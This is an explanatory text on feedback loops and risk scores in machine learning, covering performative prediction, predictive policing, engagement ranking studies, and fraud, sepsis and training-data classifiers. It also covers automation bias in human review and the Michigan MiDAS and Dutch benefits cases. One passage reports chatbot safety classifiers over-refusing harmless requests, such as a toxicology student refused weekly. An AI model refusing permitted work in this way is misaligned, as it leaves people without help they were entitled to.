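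Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The other two describe the loss. γ is its smallest upward curvature around its minimum, and β is the fastest its slope can change as the model or the data change. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, as in the loan example, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. In that example ε is 0.4, so the distance shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.6 and then to 0.64.

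If the data respond more strongly, or in jumps, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts a traffic jam on a bridge. Drivers avoid the bridge, so it stays clear. The retrained app predicts a clear bridge, the drivers return, and there is a jam. In an abstract version of this case by Perdomo and colleagues, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps are common in practice. A cut-off can cause one, because a tiny change in a score can turn an approval into a refusal.

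A stable point need not be a good one. At 10%, the bank's model is perfectly calibrated and retraining doesn't change it, but four in every ten defaults happen only because of the interest the bank charges. A model that predicted no risk would be more accurate. The bank would then charge its lowest rate, 6% of the borrowers would default, and the average squared error would be 0.06, compared with 0.09 at the stable point. Retraining doesn't lead to this better model because it treats the latest data as fixed.

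Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces. They proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data depend only weakly on the model and the loss function has enough curvature.

Minimizing prediction error is still a different goal from producing a good outcome. In another of their examples, a model predicts a biased coin whose bias grows with the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and each 10-point increase in the prediction raises the chance of heads by 2 points. The stable prediction is 75%, but the optimal one is about 83%, because predicting above 75% makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Similarly, a recommendation system could lower its error by making its users' tastes more predictable.

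Researchers have extended this theory to models that train on their own output. A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), reports that such retraining converges if a small enough share of the new training data is generated. A language model trained on too much generated text can lose some of the variety in its original data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that this has led to worries about "model collapse".

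### Patrols that follow their own records

Police records contain crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover, and officers discover crimes only where they go. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used the forecasting program PredPol to look for drug crime. They started from past police records and estimated drug use from public health data. As newly discovered crimes entered the records, PredPol kept sending police back to the same neighborhoods, and its forecasts moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

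In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained this result with a standard urn model from probability theory. Suppose the urn holds 60 red balls for past crime records from district A and 40 black balls for records from district B. Each morning the police draw a ball at random and put it back, and its color determines where the city's only patrol goes. If the patrol finds a crime, the police add another ball of that color.

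Suppose first that the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district. On an average day the urn gains 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 red balls and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 black balls, so on average the 60:40 split never changes. In any single run, chance discoveries early on push the ratio up or down until it settles. The long-run share of patrols in A follows a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40, which has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The police can collect records for decades without learning that the two districts are equally safe.

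Now suppose that the officer finds a crime on 11% of visits to B and 10% of visits to A. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52% of them to B. But about 55% of new records would then come from B, which would raise its share of patrols further. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share eventually approaches 100%, whatever the urn contained at the start.

With rates this similar, the drift would be extremely slow. From the 60:40 start, it typically takes thousands of new records for B to catch up with A, and trillions for B to get 90% of the patrols. However, PredPol relies on recent records, and discarding old ones can speed up the drift. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimates of drug use in two Oakland districts, giving each ball a 1% chance of removal per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved toward sending every patrol to one district, although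 that district had only 56.7% of the drug use.

Crimes that residents report make the urn more accurate because they enter the records no matter where the patrol goes. In the example, if reports match the true crime rates and make up half of the data, B's share settles at 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. If crime were twice as common in B as in A, B's share would settle at 73% instead of the correct 67%. The loop is therefore most dangerous for offenses that police mostly discover themselves.

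Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the discovered crimes before they reach the program. The police would discard a share of the crimes discovered in each area equal to the share of patrols sent there. In the 60:40 urn, they would discard 60% of the crimes discovered in A and 40% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, this leaves 0.06 × 0.4 = 0.024 new red balls per day and 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 new black balls, so the split moves toward 50:50. Alternatively, the police could keep every record and weight it by one divided by the probability that a patrol was there to find the crime, a method survey statisticians have used since the 1950s. A platform could correct its click data the same way, by dividing the clicks on each story by the chance that users look at its position.

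In simulations with PredPol, filtering kept the forecasts around the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. The method requires every district to have some chance of a patrol, whereas PredPol normally sends officers to the areas with the highest forecasts. Discoveries per visit must also reflect the true amount of crime. If officers make more arrests in A than in B for the same behavior, the filtered records will still overstate crime in A. All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, so it shows how patrols could drift but not how far they have drifted in any real city.

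### What engagement ranking selects

Researchers studying social media feeds with real users often compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 Twitter users. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the users about each tweet.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations, or SD) and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Users also felt somewhat worse about the other political side after reading the ranked tweets (0.17 SD).

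Overall, users said they wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the ranker increased engagement, as intended, while showing users political tweets they wanted less.

Asking users what they want does not fully solve the problem. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets per user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A platform with millions of posts might do better because it could find civil posts from opponents, which this small pool lacked.

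Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a later experiment on the social network Bluesky, in which researchers built the rankers themselves. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users with the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party.

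### Effects on political opinions

Changing a feed does not necessarily change its readers' opinions. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and a smaller amount of uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on the users' political attitudes or polarization.

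*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another experiment from the same election. The researchers showed 23,377 users about a third less content from like-minded sources and detected no effect on eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

These experiments tested what happens when a platform changes a feed that people already use. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this and also what happens when people start using a ranked feed. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The table shows the changes among users who switched feeds, in percentage points, compared with similar users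 who kept their old feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the ranked feed on were statistically significant, but none of those from switching it off were. Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty or affective polarization (hostility toward the other party). The shift in views came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

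The accounts that users followed help explain why switching off had so little effect. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations (11% of posts, compared with 27% in the chronological feed). Users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. By the end, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these users' chronological feeds than in the feeds of users who had never switched. Rankers may also have shaped the chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues used for comparison, so their results may understate the total effect of ranking.

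Another possible explanation for the difference is that people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves react differently to a ranker. The difference remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The results also apply only to one platform in one period, and X can change its ranker at any time.

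Users' own choices explain much of what they see. Milli and colleagues cite research showing that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite evidence that personal choices limit exposure to opposing views on Facebook more than ranking does. But *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) cites a finding that exposure to Facebook's feed accounts for 82% of the polarization in news consumption on the platform. Responsibility is hard to divide between users and rankers because each influences the other. For example, a user may choose to follow an activist because a ranker put the activist's posts at the top.

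### Changing what the ranker promotes

Despite the lack of an effect noted earlier, ranking can influence affective polarization. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* by changing one kind of content. They wrote a browser extension that re-sorted the ranked feeds of 1,256 X users for a week before the 2024 election. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them.

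Moving flagged posts down the feed reduced users' exposure to them by 91%. Afterward, these users felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding flagged posts to other users' feeds increased their exposure by 23%, and they felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals about three years of the recent trend in US polarization. The estimates are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect, and they do not show how long that effect lasts.

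This result is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' result. Piccardi's team showed that a ranker can affect hostility between parties if it targets hostile posts directly. Switching between X's two feeds changes many kinds of content at once, including entertainment and news, and may not change the hostile posts enough to have a measurable effect.

The Bluesky experiment included a "diversified extremity" feed, which gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to encourage constructive dialogue. Its users saw less toxic content and moral outrage than users of the engagement feed. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent or posts shared, though they could have missed a small one. A platform can apparently make its feed less hostile without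 obviously losing users' interest, at least for a few weeks.

### How much of the loop has been tested

Field experiments have shown that rankers change what people see, and Gauthier's experiment shows that this can change whom they follow. But in such experiments, most of the posts and reactions that shape the platform still come from people outside the experiment, so these studies can't show what happens when a ranker repeatedly learns from reactions to its own rankings.

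D'Ignazi and colleagues built a small system that did this. They first measured the habits of 432 participants who read news about topics such as vaccination and immigration. Participants were more likely to click on articles from their own side. Those with strong political views said they would like or share about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30% to 40% for the other participants.

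In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed based on earlier participants' clicks. One version showed everyone the same list and counted only clicks. The other kept separate lists for left, center and right, and counted a click followed by a like or share as 101 clicks. Under that rule, someone who likes or shares after half of their clicks adds an average of 51 points per click, compared with 36 for someone who does so after 35% of them. The articles that strongly partisan users prefer therefore rise, and more moderate users on the same side see them first.

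With the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, and these extra clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist articles. Centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 in the shared list but 5.5 in the list for right-leaning users, where extreme-right articles averaged 3.2.

This is direct evidence that the loop can occur with real people, but the setting was simplified. The system added up popularity points instead of retraining a predictive model, and the experiment measured clicks rather than opinions. Each version ran only three times per topic, too few for a meaningful statistical test that treats each run as one observation. The experiment also changed personalization and the reward for likes together. Only the simulations separate the two, and they suggest that personalization has the stronger effect on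 polarization.

A ranker could also change its data more indirectly, by influencing what people write. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking made participants overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content that favored their own side, and this was linked to stronger intentions to post such content. But on Bluesky, the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared over eight weeks. For now, the claim that rankers lead users to write angrier posts rests more on theory and stated intentions than on observed behavior.

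Germano and colleagues point out that experiments on a small share of users can miss effects that appear only when a platform changes its ranker for everyone. In 2018, Facebook began giving more weight to shares, comments and reactions. The team used surveys from Italy and the United States to compare people who got political information online, particularly from Facebook, with people who did not. After the change, the first group became more likely to report extreme political positions and showed more hostility toward the other side. The effect on extremism seemed to take time to appear, which could help explain why experiments lasting a few months found none.

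This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment because other influences on Facebook users may have changed at the same time. A platform could run a stronger test by assigning whole communities with few links between them to different rankers and retraining each ranker only on its own community's reactions.

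## Classifiers used as gates: thresholds and rare events

A classifier used as a gate either lets a case through or stops it, whereas a ranker only changes the order in which people see things. The case may be a payment, a benefit claim, a web page being considered for a training set, or a message to a chatbot.

### Where the threshold belongs

Suppose a model gives each benefit claim a calibrated probability p of being fraudulent. Flagging an honest claim does A dollars of harm, and missing a fraudulent one does M dollars of harm. Flagging a claim is worthwhile if p × M is larger than (1 − p) × A, so the threshold should be

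A / (A + M).

If a missed fraud costs $3,000 and a flag leads only to a $30 phone call, the agency should flag every claim with a risk above 1%. If a flag instead cuts off an honest family's income and does $9,000 of harm, the threshold should be 75%. The model is the same in both cases, but its maker can't work out the right threshold from the training data, because the costs depend on what the agency does after a flag.

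The formula needs a calibrated probability, and many commercial scores are not probabilities. It also assumes that the agency can act on every flag. An agency with enough staff to check 200 claims a week may have to set its threshold so that about 200 exceed it, however serious each type of error is.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Two rates describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of honest claims that it lets through. Suppose both are 95%, and 1% of 1,000,000 claims are fraudulent. The classifier flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 honest ones. About 84% of its 59,000 flags are wrong.

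A test on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent claims would not reveal this, because only 5% of the flags in that test would be wrong. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a rule that never flags anything is correct on 99% of all claims, while the classifier is correct on 95%.

Catching more of the fraud would barely reduce the share of flags that are wrong. Even with perfect sensitivity, that share would be 83%, because the false alarms come from the huge number of honest claims. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to 990, and only about 9% of the flags would then be wrong. Whether it is tolerable for 84% of flags to be wrong depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. It may be reasonable to phone six people to find one fraud, but it is not reasonable to fine all six.

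### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which looked for mismatches between employers' wage records and claimants' eligibility for benefits. Flagged cases often led to penalties without anyone checking them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described this process in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020).

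MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, due in 10 days for people who used online accounts and 14 days for those who used paper mail. If no answer arrived in time, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud, although it had no means of judging intent. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant had indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS then sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the state could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

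Failing to answer the questionnaire was weak evidence of fraud, because many of the people it was sent to had stopped receiving benefits long before. The agency's previous questionnaire had warned that failing to respond would result in a fraud finding, but the new one did not. One plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the agency wrote to the old address. Mendyk admitted reporting a wrong amount but said it was a mistake. The state collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk's tax refunds and wages. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations.

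The fraud findings came from fixed rules, called "logic trees", which the agency wrote and a contractor programmed. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". *Michigan turns to analytics to stop fraud, waste and abuse* (Route Fifty, 2013) reported that Michigan had also chosen SAS analytics software to detect fraud, initially using data from the unemployment agency and two other departments. If a learned model in that software played any part, it would have helped choose which claims to question, because the rules alone were enough to produce a fraud finding when a questionnaire went unanswered.

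One of the rules spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for seven weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining six. Averaged over all 13 weeks, the earnings come to $700 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. The agency found that another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, had earned $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. It demanded $4,706 for those weeks and a penalty of $18,824.

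MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud before the agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A state review of some of these cases found that 93% of the findings were wrong, the same article reports. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the review covered 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965. According to Government Technology, the agency has acknowledged that the system falsely accused about 20,000 people while running without human backup, and some of the accused faced criminal charges.

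The agency also reviewed about 28,000 findings in which staff were partly involved. It announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) that it had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454 (47.5%). Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of these reversals. Findings involving staff had fewer errors, but staff were a limited safeguard because they could apply the same logic trees. The rarity of fraud may have contributed to the false findings, but the rules would have accused honest people even if fraud had been common.

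In February 2017 the agency resolved a federal suit with a settlement that made its halt to automatic fraud findings binding (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*). Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. In a separate class action, a state court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement on January 29, 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The class had about 3,000 members (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

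The federal suit by Mendyk, Cole and others was less successful. In June 2023, an appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that two agency supervisors were immune. The remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. The court did not decide whether the notices met constitutional standards. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

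### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which sells medical-record software, released a model that regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. When a score passes a threshold, the software alerts a clinician. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the clinician's time rather than leading to a fine, so hospitals can tolerate many more false alarms than a benefits agency can.

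Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an independent test of the model in 2021, using data from 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. In just 183 of the sepsis cases, or 7%, the model identified a patient who had not received antibiotics in time.

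Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. That is a fair point, since a busy nurse can handle fewer false alarms than a team whose job is to look for sick patients. But the model was already missing two-thirds of cases, and raising the threshold can't catch any of them.

A later study explained why the model could look better in some tests than in others. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports results for 77,000 hospitalized adults. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when scores from the whole stay were included. This fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only scores from before a blood culture was ordered. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they suspect an infection,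 so the model's scores partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested locally tuned copies on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They compared the health systems using the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

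| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Visits without sepsis that were flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. It kept most of its accuracy when the team counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But a threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The base rate also affects how many flags are correct. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the fewest false alarms per healthy patient, but a smaller share of its flags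 were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The table leaves out the 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan that met the criteria before a blood count was available. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour until that count is available, so a hospital that relied on the alarm alone would miss all of these cases.

The results also depend on what counts as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently in the Mass General Brigham hospitals and evaluated the same scores against three standard definitions. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition Epic had used to train the model, it was 0.89 overall but fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first order for lactic acid. Doctors use this blood test when they suspect sepsis, so the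 new version may still get some of its accuracy from their suspicions, at least in some hospitals.

All of these figures treat a hospital stay as one case, but clinicians receive alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version both ways on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine near Boston. Per stay, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alarms for each correct one; per prediction, it was 0.62, with about 24. Evaluating per stay makes the model look better because, for a patient who develops sepsis, it uses only the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms.

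Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for several hours to spare their staff. In the Tufts data, an eight-hour mute reduced the AUC per prediction to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off early false alarms. If staff respond to an alert at 8 a.m. and find nothing, and the patient develops sepsis at 3 p.m., the mute blocks any warning in between.

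Tufts used a version without local tuning, which may explain part of its poor result. The tuned copies in Wong and colleagues' study had a per-prediction AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis within 12 hours, but they also produced 21 to 35 alerts for every case caught in that time. Whether so many alerts are worthwhile depends on what staff do with them and whether more patients recover as a result, which none of these studies measured.

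### Filters that remove training data

Developers also use gates to filter the text that they train language models on. A simple version is a blocklist, which drops every document that contains a forbidden word. Developers filtered C4, a large collection of web text, with a list originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. Blocking a suggestion barely affects the user, but in C4 a single listed word, such as "sex", removed a whole document.

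*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined the documents that the list had removed. Only about 31% of those sampled belonged to groups with mostly sexual content, and other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list removed 42% of documents that were probably in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned gay or lesbian people, and many of these documents were not offensive.

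A learned filter can take context into account, but when its targets are rare, most of its removals can be mistakes, as with rare fraud. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains dangerous instructions, and a filter catches 95% of these pages while wrongly removing 1% of the others. From a billion pages, it removes 95,000 dangerous ones and about 10 million harmless ones, so 99% of its removals are mistakes. The developer will hardly notice losing 1% of the data if the mistakes are spread evenly, but the model may learn much less about a dialect or a branch of biology if they are concentrated there.

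In August 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which it used a learned filter to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, and the company found no significant loss on general tests. Such tests may miss damage to a small subject or dialect, so a developer would also need to check a sample of what the filter removed. Nobody else is likely to report mistakes, because the writers of the removed pages don't know that a filter rejected their work.

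### Classifiers around a chatbot

Some developers place classifiers around a finished chatbot to check users' messages and the chatbot's answers and block dangerous ones. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a chatbot with such classifiers refused 0.38 percentage points more often than without them in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant. In January 2026, the company reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version of the system.

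These rates are low, but chatbots have many conversations. In a million harmless ones, 0.38% is 3,800 refusals and 0.05% is 500. If another ten conversations were dangerous and the classifiers stopped them all, about 98% of the newer version's refusals would still be mistakes. That is probably acceptable if the user can rephrase the question, but it would be much harder to defend if each refusal also closed the user's account. The average rate also doesn't show which users are refused. A toxicology student may be refused every week, while someone who asks only for recipes may never be.

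## Risk scores and the people who act on them

Many organizations put a person between a risk score and the decision, and describe the score as advice. This protects people only if the reviewer notices wrong scores and can change the decision. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice without checking it properly. It includes following wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the computer gave no warning.

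### How advice becomes a decision

A risk score can work like a decision when rejecting it takes more effort than accepting it. Suppose a benefits officer must finish 40 files in an eight-hour day. Accepting a score takes 8 minutes, but rejecting one takes 30 because the officer has to write down reasons and get a supervisor's signature. The officer has time to reject at most seven scores. If ten are wrong, at least three wrong decisions go through, even if the officer recognizes all ten errors.

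Defaults also lead officers to follow the score. If the form arrives with the recommended result already filled in, an officer who does nothing agrees with it. Fear of blame may also discourage overrides, since an officer can blame the software for a mistake only if they followed the score. Managers can add to the pressure by judging staff on how closely their decisions match the scores.

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has seen such pressures in real agencies. He notes in a university news item that the people overseeing algorithms often have tight schedules and many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

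### What people do with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

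| Experience of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. All of them had the image in front of them, so they had the information to disagree.

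Training people to use AI does not remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. The researchers planted errors in one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice.

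In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct a biased score in hiring by asking 528 participants to choose among equally qualified candidates of different races. With no advice or unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favored one race, participants chose the candidates it recommended up to 90% of the time.

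Even accurate scores can change decisions in unwanted ways, because they draw attention to risk and away from other things that matter. Green and Yiling Chen showed this in 2021 with 2,140 members of the public, who made simulated decisions about bail and government loans for home repairs. Participants who saw a risk score predicted risk more accurately, but they also weighed risk differently in their decisions. In the loan task they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the bail task the change in weighting increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. An agency that checked only the accuracy of its staff's predictions would have seen an improvement in both tasks.

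### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022) examined 41 policies that tell governments to keep people involved in algorithmic decisions in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some stress that staff may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence contradicts this.

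Green also argues that when human oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a bad score easier to adopt. The agency can defend the score by saying that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and then win public approval before using the algorithm.

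This is a strong argument against assuming that a reviewer is a safeguard, but a weaker claim about what reviewers can do, because the results vary a great deal with the task. The policy conclusion still holds, since an agency whose review works should be able to show that it does.

### Reviewers who improve the result

The best-known counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A model scores each report from 1 to 20, using records the county already holds. For a time, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the model's advice when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.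 Staff did not know about the fault, but they had information from the call that was not among the model's inputs.

Hotline staff also changed who was investigated. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of the county's decisions and found a 9% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The gap would have been 20% if staff had followed the model alone. The smaller gap does not prove that staff chose the right cases, though interviews suggested that they were deliberately correcting for the model's limits.

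Some reviewers make decisions worse by overriding a risk score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated how well bail judges in a US city did when they overrode one. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant facts that it lacked.

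Review often fails to help because reviewers overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Suppose a score leads to the right decision in 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer catches half of the ten mistakes but also overturns 10% of the 90 correct decisions. The reviewer fixes five decisions and spoils nine, so the number of wrong decisions rises from ten to 14. If the score were right in only 70 cases, the same reviewer would fix 15 and spoil seven, reducing the number of wrong decisions from 30 to 22. The more accurate a score is, the better a reviewer has to be at distinguishing its mistakes from its correct results.

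Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people.

In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest score and one read the rest, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every scan without AI. In results published in 2025 for about 106,000 women, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the comparison group, with 44% fewer readings. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the AI group also had slightly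 fewer cancers that came to light between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), though this difference could be due to chance.

Unlike the mammography experiment, MASAI tested the whole procedure on real patients. Its score mainly determined how much attention a scan received, and a radiologist still looked at every image. It is unclear from the trial how much of the gain came from this arrangement and how much from the marks on the images, but the trial is good evidence that reviewers can do better with a score than without one.

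### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check. The model was trained on earlier applications and scored each new one, and the highest-scoring applications went to a civil servant. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the civil servant received no information about why an application had scored highly. A reviewer in that position knows only that the score is high, and has to look for something in the application that would justify it.

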